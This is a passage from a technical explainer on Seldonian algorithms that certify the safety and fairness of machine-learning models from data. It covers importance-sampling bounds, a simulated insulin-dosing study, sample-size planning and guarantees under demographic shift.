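If this holds for two different values of p with the same x and y, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. So all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates or the prediction is perfect.

Tolerances reduce these conflicts but don't remove them. If 95% of the hospital's admissions were correct, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, well within a limit of 0.10, but the hospital may not be able to train a model that good. One NeurIPS referee pointed out that RobinHood's algorithmic advance doesn't remove these formal restrictions.

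The five measures from 2019 are different, because a coin toss satisfies all of them at once. The trouble is that a useful model may not. If both groups have the same error rates, their positive rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂) · (1 − FNR − FPR),

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true rates. The second factor is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. In the student example, where the true rates are 60% and 40%, a demographic parity limit of 0.15 leaves room for a good classifier, with error rates of 12.5% each. A limit of 0.02 would require error rates that add up to at least 90%.

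Given enough data, a Seldonian algorithm might satisfy that stricter request by returning a classifier that is barely better than guessing. Such a classifier can pass the safety test because it meets the constraints. To avoid this, a user can add an accuracy constraint, as Weber and colleagues did, and the algorithm should then return "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues describe a request that no model can meet. In the hiring example, average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Suppose the user wants the groups to differ by at most 0.1 in average prediction and by at most 0.1 in average error. The gap in errors is the gap in predictions minus the aptitude gap of 2, so the gap in predictions would have to be both at most 0.1 and at least 1.9. Every candidate model therefore breaks at least one limit, and with δ = 0.05 for each limit, the algorithm returns a model in at most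 5% of runs.

In the other runs it returns "No Solution Found", the same message it gives when there is too little data, so the user can't tell whether to collect more records or change the constraints. A rough estimate of each group's true rate or average is often enough to detect conflicts like these before collecting more data.

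## How can a new policy be certified from data collected under an old one?

RobinHood and ELF use importance sampling to judge a new decision rule from old records, but only for one decision per person. Many treatments involve a sequence of decisions. A person with diabetes injects insulin before every meal, and each dose affects their blood sugar at the next meal. A new dosing policy can therefore lead to situations that are rare in the records, which makes the policy much harder to certify.

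### Reweighting the old records

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The state is whatever the decision may depend on, such as the current blood sugar level. Each action leads to a reward and a new state. A trajectory τ (tau) is the record of one whole sequence of T steps:

τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_T, a_T, r_T).

The return R(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The performance of a policy, ρ(π) (rho), is its average return over all the trajectories it could produce. The behavior policy π_b produced the data, and the evaluation policy π_e is the one the user wants to judge without running it.

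In their 2015 paper on policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues multiply each recorded return by an importance weight:

weighted return = R(τ) · w(τ), where w(τ) = Π π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t), multiplied over t = 1, …, T.

The weight measures how much more likely the new policy is to produce that trajectory than the old one. A trajectory's probability depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds, for example how the body reacts to a dose. The response to an action is the same whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel in the ratio Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b), which equals w(τ). The user therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works to compute the weight.

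The weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. Its average over trajectories from the old policy is

Σ Pr(τ|π_b) · R(τ) · Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) · R(τ) = ρ(π_e).

Suppose a hospital gives a random 25% of its patients a high dose of a drug and the rest a standard dose. On the high dose 80% recover, and on the standard dose 60% do. A new policy would give each dose to half of the patients, so 70% would recover. To estimate this from the old records, each patient is weighted by the probability of their dose under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is 0.50/0.25 = 2 for the high dose and 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 for the standard dose. If recovery counts as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the average weighted return is 0.25 · 0.80 · 2 + 0.75 · 0.60 · 2/3 = 0.70, which matches the recovery rate under the new policy.

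The ratios multiply over many steps. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. The ratio is 2 at each step where the coin picked the first action and 0 at every other step. A trajectory that matches the new policy at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million, and all other trajectories have a weight of 0. Only about one trajectory in a million matches, so a data set of 100,000 trajectories will most likely contain none. The estimate is then zero, however good the new policy is.

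Smaller changes to a policy are much easier to judge. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule of thumb called the effective sample size, the number of records from the new policy that would give an equally good estimate. It roughly equals the number of old records divided by their average squared weight. The table applies it to the coin-tossing policy.

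| Chance that the new policy takes the first action | Largest weight after 20 steps | Effective size of 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6.7 | 82,000 |
| 75% | 3,300 | 1,150 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | less than 1 |

### Cutting off the largest returns

To certify a policy, the user needs a lower confidence bound on its performance, but the huge weights make the usual bounds too loose to be useful. Thomas and colleagues show this on a simplified version of Mountain Car with 20 decisions per trajectory. The two policies' action probabilities differed by a factor of at most about 3 at any single step, but the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. In 100,000 trajectories, the largest weighted return observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The margins of Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound both grow with the largest possible value, even if no value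 near it ever occurs.

To fix this, they replace every weighted return above some number c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the cut returns is also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones. They then apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the cut returns, subtracting its margin from their sample mean. The last term of that margin is proportional to the range of outcomes, which is now c instead of the largest possible weighted return. On Mountain Car the best c was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009, compared with about 130,000 without the cut.

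Raising c widens the margin, but lowering it makes the cut remove more of the mean. The proof requires c to be fixed in advance, so the algorithm uses 1/20 of the trajectories to predict which c will give the highest bound, then computes the bound from the other 19/20.

Thomas and colleagues compared four 95% lower bounds on the same 100,000 trajectories.

| Method | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
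| Cut at c, then empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless because no return is below zero. Anderson's bound does better because it depends on the largest return in the sample rather than the largest possible return. But it requires identically distributed outcomes, so the trajectories must all come from a single old policy. The new bound also works when several old policies produced the data, because the weighted returns still have the same mean.

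The more recent bounds described earlier could make the choice of c unnecessary. For a lower bound, Gaffke's method adds an imaginary trajectory with a return of 0 and never uses the top of the range. The betting method doesn't need it either. A gambler who bets that performance is above a target m multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ(X − m) after each weighted return X. As long as λ is at most 1/m, the wealth can't become negative, however large X is.

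Cutting works only for lower bounds, because it would make an upper bound too low. To limit a harm, the user can compute a lower bound on the share of trajectories without that harm.

### From a bound to a better policy

The algorithm in the 2015 paper on policy improvement uses this bound for the safety test described earlier. It puts 1/5 of the trajectories in the candidate data and the rest in the safety data. To test a candidate, it computes the weighted return of every trajectory in the safety data, with the candidate as the evaluation policy. The candidate passes if the lower bound on its performance is at least the user's minimum, ρ_min.

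In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ_min to an estimate of the old policy's performance. The guarantee doesn't cover the error in this estimate. If the estimate is too low, a new policy can meet the minimum and still be worse than the old one.

Collecting data in rounds helps, because each approved policy produces trajectories that are more relevant to the next improvement. With 200 trajectories and the approximate bounds, a single round on Mountain Car reached an average return of about 0.6. Daedalus2, which switches to each newly approved policy, reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

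In the paper on policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which the policy chose between two types of advertisement. They built a simulator from data on visitors to a large company's website. Each trajectory had 20 decisions, and each click earned a reward of 1. Visitors clicked on about 0.38% of the old policy's advertisements and 0.43% of the new policy's. That is an average of 0.0765 and 0.086 clicks per trajectory, so most trajectories contained no clicks.

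With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077 clicks, slightly above the old policy's 0.0765. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803, which guaranteed a gain of about 5% when the true gain was 12%. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

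The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could gather 2 million trajectories in about a week. Few hospitals could gather that many in years. The new bound made certification possible for a busy website, but applications with less data need lower-variance estimates.

Weighting each reward separately can help, because a later action can't affect an earlier reward. The reward at step t needs only the ratios up to step t. In the coin-tossing example, the reward at the first step has a weight of at most 2 instead of a million. Thomas combined a version of this with the cut-off bound in his dissertation. In a marketing simulation there, 100,000 trajectories gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, compared with 0.432% for the old policy. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

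Another way to reduce the variation is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

self-normalized estimate = Σ w(τ) R(τ) / Σ w(τ).

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and leaves the unweighted return, so on average the estimate equals the old policy's performance. With more data, it shifts toward the new policy's performance. This does little harm if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one, because a worse policy looks at most about as good as the old one. The bias matters if the user wants to certify an absolute level, such as a recovery rate of at least 70%.

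Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a guaranteed lower bound from the self-normalized estimate v̂ for one-step decisions. It has the form

bound = B(v̂ − ε) − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The margin ε depends on how unevenly the weights are spread over the records. B, a factor of at most 1, corrects for the bias and shrinks as the policies become more different. The last term accounts for chance differences in which people appear in the n records. A computer can estimate ε and B by using the old policy's known probabilities to redraw the recorded people's actions many times.

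Kuzborskij and colleagues report that their bound was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real data and led to better choices among policies. They also found that choosing the policy with the highest estimate, instead of the one with the highest lower bound, can lead to large losses. However, their theorem assumes that exactly one action is right for each person, as when sorting items into categories, so it wouldn't apply to a patient who might recover on either of two drugs.

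### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which harms health in the long term. Too much can make it dangerously low and cause confusion, coma or even death. The policy was a simple formula for the dose before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

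Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per deciliter, with a target of 108. CF and CR are settings that doctors adjust for each person. Suppose someone has a blood sugar of 158 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, they inject 4 + 6 = 10 units of insulin. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, they inject about 12 units. For the patient in this study, the first pair of settings was close to ideal, while the second often led to low blood sugar.

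The patient was one of ten adults in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. The researchers assumed a doctor had proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The old policy drew a new pair at random from these ranges each day. The algorithm could keep these ranges or switch to one of 27 smaller regions within them, each a quarter of the size.

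This design avoids multiplying weights because the random draw happens once a day instead of at every meal. Each day has only one ratio, which is 4 if its settings lie inside the smaller region and 0 if they don't. The algorithm leaves out the days outside the region and rescales the rest, which in effect averages the days inside it. With 75 days of data, that is about 19 days per region. To reduce the noise further, the researchers used predictions from the simulator with slightly different patient settings.

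The constraint was that the new policy must not make low blood sugar more common or more severe. For every minute of the day, the algorithm computed (108 − blood sugar)² / 1623 if the level was below 108, and zero otherwise. The expected daily average of these numbers could not be higher under the new policy than under the old one, with δ = 0.05. The primary objective penalized deviations from 108 in both directions but counted low levels twice as heavily as high ones.

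Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm could test each one on all the data. It divided δ by 28 to account for the 27 candidates and a bound on the old policy's performance. The earlier algorithm had only estimated that performance. The algorithm then chose the region with the best estimated objective among those that passed. It was quasi-Seldonian because it used the t-test. The comparison algorithm was the same but had no constraint.

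The researchers ran 200 trials. With little data, the comparison algorithm often chose a region that increased low blood sugar, and it did this in more than 5% of trials until it had about 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a region. It returned a new policy in some trials with one month of data, in many with about 75 days, and in all with about five months.

The constraint caused little delay, because the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the point where the unconstrained algorithm became reasonably safe. The Seldonian algorithm can identify this point from one patient's data, whereas a doctor can't find it for the unconstrained algorithm by running it 200 times on the same patient.

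The measure of low blood sugar also suited the t-test, which is unreliable when a few very bad days dominate the mean. This measure is above zero whenever blood sugar is below the target of 108, which is not a dangerous level. When the researchers instead constrained the time spent at or below 70, the algorithm needed more data, probably because more of the measurements were zero.

They also tried a constraint on the time spent at or above 180, because the original constraint had allowed high blood sugar to become more common. None of the 27 regions could both satisfy this constraint and improve the objective, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. In further tests on all ten simulated adults, with four constraints and 32 trials of each combination, the failure rate stayed well below 5%.

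Thomas and colleagues call the study a proof of principle and warn against using the algorithm on patients as it stands. The dosing formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation leaves out exercise, which can strongly affect blood sugar. They also didn't compare the algorithm with the adaptive dosing systems already in clinical use.

Collecting the data would also be risky, because a real patient would have to spend one to five months on randomly varied settings, some of which often cause low blood sugar. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so a doctor would have to keep the patient safe during data collection by other means.

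### What the old records must contain

To compute the weights, the user has to know how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action. A website that chooses advertisements at random can store these probabilities. Doctors don't choose treatments with known probabilities, so a hospital would have to estimate the probabilities from its records, and the bounds don't cover errors in those estimates. Even a very large data set might not remove these errors. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked sicker, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the high dose will seem less effective than it is.

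The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action that the new policy might take. In their 2015 paper on policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues prove that when no return is negative, missing actions can only lower the average weighted return. A lower bound on performance therefore remains valid, although it may be too low to be useful.

Estimating a new policy's harm rate directly can understate the harm if the policy takes actions that are missing from the old data. Suppose a new policy would give 30% of patients a drug that the hospital has never used. The records contain no harm from this drug, so the weighted harm rate counts those patients as unharmed. If the hospital instead estimates the share of patients who are unharmed, the missing 30% add nothing to that share, so they count as harmed.

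When the old policy's action probabilities are unknown, the user can try to model the environment. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna and colleagues (2016) fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, simulate the new policy in it, and average the returns. They get a lower bound with a simple bootstrap, repeating the procedure on each resampled set of trajectories.

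Hanna and colleagues tested their model-based bootstrap on Mountain Car and on a task in which a point has to move past cliffs to reach a goal. It gave tight lower bounds with less data than bootstraps based on importance sampling. But when they used a model of the wrong form on the cliff task, the bound settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't correct it. This error was on the safe side. A model that underestimates the danger of the cliffs could instead make the bound too high, and with a large data set the result would look precise. They derived a limit on this kind of bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

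Their second method corrects the model's predictions with importance sampling. If the model is good, the corrections are small, so large weights multiply small numbers and the estimate varies less. If the model is wrong, the weighted records still correct its errors as the data grow. However, this method needs the old policy's probabilities, and in small data sets it has the same bias toward the old policy's performance as the self-normalized estimate.

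Hanna and colleagues recommend the combined method when the quality of the model is uncertain. If the old policy's action probabilities are unknown, the model alone may be the only option. They also recommend it if the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, because a trajectory's weight is then zero if the old policy chose differently at any step. An old policy that never varies its actions is a problem for every method, since its records don't show what other actions would do. The combined method and the model alone both rely on the bootstrap, so they are quasi-Seldonian at best. For a strict guarantee, Hanna and colleagues still recommend importance sampling with a bound like the one from 2015.

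### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

The split-and-test algorithm returns either a complete new policy or nothing. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues introduced an alternative called SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which can change the old policy in some states and keep it in others. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the old policy, not resampling data.

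SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. The algorithm can change the other probabilities, and it chooses the policy that performs best in a model estimated from the data. Suppose 10% of patients with kidney disease receive drug B, and the records contain only four such cases. The new policy would still give drug B to 10% of these patients. If the records contain 500 cases of each drug for patients with healthy kidneys, the new policy could switch all of those patients to the better drug.

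SPIBB considers only policies whose improvement it can estimate accurately from the data, which also makes the problem easier to solve. An alternative is to consider every environment that is plausible given the data and look for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement across all of them. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija et al., 2021) points out that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases efficiently.

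Satija and colleagues extended the approach to several objectives, such as survival and side effects. Because a policy that improves a weighted total could still make one objective worse, their version adds a separate constraint for each. The constraints are based on the estimated advantage of the new policy's actions, which is how much better they are than the old policy's usual choices. Like the Seldonian diabetes algorithm, this version can improve one measure while limiting the risk of making another worse.

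These methods model one step at a time, so they don't multiply weights over a whole trajectory. But they need a finite number of states and enough records in each. To use them for insulin doses, a designer would have to sort blood sugar levels and meals into categories. The methods also assume that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Importance sampling over whole trajectories doesn't need this assumption, as long as the old policy's decisions depended only on recorded information.

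## How much data is needed, and how often is no model returned?

The advertising website needed millions of trajectories, while the simulated diabetes patient needed a few months of data. In his dissertation, Thomas treats the safety test as a statistical hypothesis test, which makes such differences predictable. The hypothesis to reject is that the candidate breaks the limit, and δ caps the probability of rejecting it wrongly. The test's power is the probability that a safe candidate passes. It largely determines the solution rate, the share of runs that return a model.

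### The distance to the limit

Suppose the hospital's candidate has a true harm rate of 3%, the limit is 5% and δ = 0.05. The hospital wants the candidate to pass with 90% probability.

With m safety cases, the test adds a margin of about C/√m to the observed harm rate. For Hoeffding's inequality, C is √(ln(20)/2) = 1.224. For a near-exact test, such as the exact binomial bound, C is about 1.645 · √(0.05 · 0.95) = 0.358.

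The observed rate also varies by chance. In 90% of samples it is at most 1.28 standard deviations above the true rate, which is 1.28 · √(0.03 · 0.97)/√m = 0.219/√m. The candidate passes in all those samples if

0.03 + 0.219/√m + C/√m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ((C + 0.219) / 0.02)².

This gives about 830 safety cases for the near-exact test and 5,200 for Hoeffding's test. With the 1,000 cases from the earlier example, the candidate would pass the exact binomial test 94% of the time and would pass Hoeffding's less than once in 10,000 runs.

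The 0.02 in the formula is the distance between the true rate and the limit. Because the formula squares this distance, halving it requires roughly four times as much data.

| True harm rate | Near-exact test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 1,100 |
| 2% | 320 | 2,200 |
| 3% | 830 | 5,200 |
| 4% | 3,700 | 21,800 |
| 4.5% | 15,600 | 89,000 |

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) contains a cruder calculation that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. If ε is half the distance to the limit and m is the number of cases, the observed rate exceeds the true rate by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). For the hospital, ε is 0.01, so with 15,000 cases this probability is below 5%. Hoeffding's margin is then no larger than the other half of the distance, so the candidate passes at least 95% of the time.

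A hospital rarely knows its candidate model's true rate in advance, but it can try several plausible values in the formula before it starts. If the best model it expects has a rate of 4.5%, for example, 1,000 safety cases will usually be too few.

### Rare harms and small groups

Certifying a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases with no harms, by the earlier rule (3 divided by the limit). With Hoeffding's bound, it would take 150 million.

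Even 30,000 cases are enough only if the model's true harm rate is far below the limit. A model that harms 1 patient in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without harm. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. If the hospital instead collected about 255,000 cases, the exact binomial test would allow up to 17 harms, and the model at half the limit would pass 90% of the time.

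Small groups cause a similar problem. Suppose the hospital applies its 5% limit separately to a group that makes up 2% of its patients. To pass a model with a 3% harm rate in that group, it needs about 830 safety cases from the group, or 41,500 in total if it samples patients at random.

When the constraint limits the gap between two groups, extra data from the larger group hardly helps. With 9,500 men and 500 women, Hoeffding's margin on the difference between their rates is 0.056. Another 9,500 men would reduce it only to 0.055, while another 500 women would reduce it to 0.041. The regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues designed in 2019 pairs people from the two groups and ignores anyone left over, so it would discard 9,000 of the original 9,500 men.

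The hospital can collect more records from the smaller group. This doesn't bias a rate within that group, as long as the hospital picks the group's members at random. But the records would no longer match the population's proportions, so a constraint on the whole population would require reweighting them.

### What the published experiments report

In the hiring example, Thomas and colleagues measured how the solution rate rises with the amount of data. They kept the limit of 0.1 on the gap and ran 200 trials at each data size. The version with the t-test needed about 10,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of the trials. The version with Hoeffding's inequality was more cautious, so it needed about 300,000. It never returned a model that broke the limit, so its real error rate was far below the permitted 5%.

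Other experiments give a similar picture at different scales.

| Experiment | Amount of data | Runs that returned a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, t-test | 10,000 applicants | about half |
| Hiring, Hoeffding | 300,000 applicants | about half |
| Delayed impact (ELF) | under 1,000 records | none |
| Delayed impact (ELF) | 4,096 records | 91% |
| Insulin dosing, t-test | about 5 months | all |
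| Mountain Car, cut-off bound | 50 trajectories | none |

These figures don't apply to other problems, because each depends on how far the available models are from the limit. The hiring limit conflicts directly with accuracy, so the search ends up with models close to the limit, and certifying those takes a lot of data.

When Thomas and colleagues predicted students' grades, their t-test algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 trials. Each trial left out one student and trained on the rest, so any two training sets were almost identical. The trials therefore show that the algorithms can return a model from this data set, but not how often they would do so with a fresh sample of students.

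An algorithm can also be guaranteed in advance to find an improvement. Thomas gives the example of conservative policy iteration, an older method by Kakade and Langford. If the current policy is far enough from the best one, the method will, with high probability, replace it with a better one after a fixed amount of data. But on a small grid navigation task, Thomas found that it needed more data for a single improvement than his own methods needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. His methods aren't guaranteed to return a policy, but with 5,000 trajectories they returned one in every trial of one experiment.

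### How to split the data

More candidate data helps the search find a better model, but it leaves less safety data to help that model pass the safety test. Thomas and colleagues used one-fifth of the data for the search in 2015, though other splits are possible.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 records and uses a near-exact test. The table shows how safe a candidate must be to pass 90% of the time.

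| Share of data for the search | Safety cases | Highest true harm rate that passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| One half | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Four fifths | 400 | 2.3% |

Giving the search half of the data instead of one fifth is therefore worthwhile if the extra 600 records help it find a model whose harm rate is at least 0.3 percentage points lower, or one that is much more accurate and only slightly less safe. That is plausible for a neural network with many parameters but unlikely for a formula with two settings, so the best split depends on the type of model.

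The user has to fix the split in advance, as *SNPL* does in the version of the 2015 algorithm it uses for comparison. Trying several splits and keeping one that passes would give the algorithm several chances to pass an unsafe model.

Even the best split can waste data. *Chiseling* (2025) studies how to find a subgroup of patients who benefit enough from a treatment. It compares ordinary splitting, with a t-test on the held-out part, to an interactive method that can start from the same split. In two sets of simulated clinical trials, the interactive method did better at every sample size and every split. In one case with 1,500 patients, its best expected utility was 38% higher than the best from splitting. Selecting a subgroup is an easier problem to adapt than training a general model, so the gain may not carry over, but it suggests that low solution rates are partly due to splitting the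 data.

### What a returned model tells the user

δ is a limit on the share of all runs that return an unsafe model, including runs that return no model, so the share of returned models that are unsafe can be far above 5%. Thomas gives the extreme example of an algorithm that ignores its data, returns "No Solution Found" in 95% of runs and returns a bad policy in the other 5%. It satisfies the guarantee even though every policy it returns is bad.

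*Conformal Policy Control* describes the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the deployed policy satisfies the constraints. This is correct only if the fallback is also counted as satisfying them.

The share of returned models that are unsafe depends on the candidates and on the test's power. If a fraction q of candidates are unsafe and each of those passes with probability 5%, the share is

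0.05q / (0.05q + (1 − q) · power).

In the earlier example, 90% of candidates were unsafe, half of the safe ones passed the test, and nearly half of the models returned were unsafe. If 60% of the safe candidates passed instead, 43% of the models returned would still be unsafe, although the guarantee holds in both cases.

| Unsafe candidates | Power 20% | Power 60% | Power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
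| 50% | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 69% | 43% | 33% |

With more safety data, the algorithm therefore returns a model more often, and the user has more reason to trust it. Good candidate selection matters even more, as the table shows.

The table is also pessimistic, because 5% is the chance that a model just over the limit passes, and worse models pass less often. With 1,000 safety cases and the exact binomial test, a model with a 6% harm rate passes about once in 1,000 runs, and one with an 8% rate almost never passes. An unsafe model that passes is therefore probably only slightly unsafe if the safety data set is large, but it could be much worse if the data set is small.

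### After "No Solution Found"

A failed test doesn't show that the candidate is unsafe. How much the hospital can learn from a failure depends on the test's power, which is the chance that a safe model passes. With 1,000 safety cases and the exact binomial test, a failure suggests that the candidate's harm rate is above 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would pass 94% of the time. With Hoeffding's bound, the hospital learns almost nothing from a failure.

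If the test gives an upper bound of 5.3% on the candidate's harm rate, the hospital can relax its limit to 5.3% and accept the same candidate without raising the error probability, though this means giving up its original limit. The bound has at most a 5% chance of being below the true rate, whatever limit the hospital sets. The hospital cannot adjust δ in the same way, because choosing δ after seeing the data amounts to picking whatever error probability lets the model pass.

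Each new candidate tested adds another chance of error. Daedalus, a 2015 algorithm that looks for one improvement after another, collects more data and tries a new candidate after a failed test. Thomas and colleagues wrote that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k attempts is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and ten attempts, the limit is 50% instead of 10%.

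The corrected limit is the sum of the separate error probabilities, so the true probability of error may be lower. For ten independent tests, each with an error probability of at most 5%, the sum is 50%, but the probability of approving at least one bad policy is at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Thomas left open whether the lower limit also applies to Daedalus, whose attempts share candidate data.

Collecting fresh safety data for each attempt keeps that attempt's error probability at δ, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of attempts. At δ = 0.05, if every candidate is just over the limit, a hospital that keeps trying has a better than even chance of returning an unsafe model within 14 attempts. To keep the total error probability at or below δ, the hospital must also divide δ among the attempts. With five planned attempts, it can test each candidate at δ/5 = 0.01.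 If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can use δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, because these values never add up to more than δ. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. On the fifth attempt, at δ/32, a candidate with a 3% harm rate needs about 1,900 cases, compared with 830 at δ.

If the hospital divides δ over a fixed number of attempts, it can reuse its safety data, provided that nobody learns anything from a failed test except that it failed. The candidate data then determine which model would come next after each failure, so the list of possible candidates is fixed before anyone opens the safety data, and the argument for testing twenty models at δ/20 applies. That argument no longer holds if an analyst sees which patients the first model harmed and designs the second to avoid those harms.

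The hospital could also divide its safety data into equal parts and use one for each attempt. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) proves that, for large samples and under mild conditions, splitting the data equally is the best way to keep several tests independent when the aim is to protect the least efficient test. But according to the paper, splitting is probably not the best procedure in practice, partly because it limits the number of analyses.

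Reusing the safety data is better for the hospital than splitting it, if the hospital can keep the details of failed tests secret. If it splits its 4,150 safety cases into five parts, each attempt has 830 cases, and a candidate needs a harm rate of 3% or less to pass 90% of the time. If it reuses all 4,150 cases for each attempt and tests at δ/5, a candidate can pass that often with a harm rate of up to 3.8%. Reuse also keeps the total error probability within 5%, whereas five separate tests, each at the full δ, would allow up to 23%.

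### Checking while the data arrive

A hospital might also want to retest one fixed model as new cases come in and stop as soon as it passes. This is unsafe with an ordinary bound, because each test is another chance for a model that exceeds the limit to pass by luck. If the hospital tests often enough for long enough, a model barely over the limit will almost certainly pass at some point.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can check the bound after every case and stop at any time.

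The betting method described earlier gives such a guarantee with no change to its bets. By Ville's inequality, if a model's harm rate is at or above the limit, the gambler's wealth has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The hospital can therefore approve the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20, even if the sample isn't finished.

Early stopping can save data. With bets of λ = 0.4 and a true harm rate of 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0049 per case. The model passes when this logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 620 cases on average, compared with the 830 that a single near-exact test needs for 90% power. The number varies a lot, and roughly one run in ten would need more than 1,150 cases. A hospital that can keep collecting data may accept this variation, but early stopping helps little when the set of records is fixed.

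A confidence sequence accounts only for repeated checks of the same model. If the hospital drops one candidate and starts testing another, it has to reserve part of δ for the second.

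## Does the guarantee survive a change in the population or the environment?

Every bound so far assumes that the hospital's future patients come from the same population as the patients in its safety data. Suppose the hospital serves two groups, and its model makes harmful decisions for 2% of patients in group A and 8% in group B. As long as 80% of patients belong to group A, the overall harm rate is 0.80 · 2% + 0.20 · 8% = 3.2%. The model meets the 5% limit, and with enough safety data it will almost certainly pass the test.

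Then a nearby hospital closes, and the mix changes to 40% group A and 60% group B. The harm rate rises to 5.6%, although the model treats each patient as before. The rate exceeds the limit whenever group B makes up more than half of the patients. More safety data wouldn't have prevented this, because it would only have made the estimate of the old 3.2% rate more precise.

The hospital could apply the limit to each group separately, since a group's harm rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. But this model would then fail even if group B were certain to remain a small minority.

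### When only the group shares change

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, introduced a class of Seldonian algorithms called Shifty. These algorithms certify a model for a population with different group shares, without any data from that population. The user names a demographic attribute T, such as race or age group. The shares of the groups may change, but within each group everything must stay the same:

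Pr(features, true answer, fairness attribute | T = t) is equal before and after the change, for every group t.

The constraint may protect a different attribute from the one whose proportions change. For example, a university might want similar error rates for men and women while the racial mix of its applicants changes.

If the user knows the new shares, the safety test uses importance sampling again, with groups in place of actions. It weights each outcome by the group's new share divided by its old share. For the hospital, the weights are 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for group A and 0.60/0.20 = 3 for group B. The average weighted outcome is 0.80 · 2% · 0.5 + 0.20 · 8% · 3 = 5.6%, the harm rate in the new population. The algorithm then computes an upper bound on this average as usual.

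A constraint on a false positive rate concerns only the patients who didn't need admission, so the weights must use each group's share of those patients. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B don't need admission. Group B's share of such patients then rises from 14% to 50%, so its weight is 3.5 instead of the 3 calculated from its share of all patients. The algorithm estimates the 90% and the 60% from the training data, but the bound doesn't account for error in those estimates.

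Reweighting also makes the test less powerful. For example, a safer model with harm rates of 2% and 4% would harm 3.2% of patients in the new mix. For it to pass a t-test 90% of the time would take about 2,000 safety cases from the old population, compared with about 820 from the new one.

Users rarely know the new shares exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each group. It searches those ranges for the mix that gives the highest upper bound, and returns the model only if that bound is within the limit. As with RobinHood's bound on the best available policy, the user doesn't need to divide δ among the possible mixes, because the highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the true mix is also too low.

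If group B's share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the original model's worst-case harm rate is 4.4%, and the model could still pass with enough data. If the share could reach 60%, the model should fail. Allowing any share from 0% to 100% has much the same effect as setting a separate limit for each group.

### Simulated shifts and two reproductions

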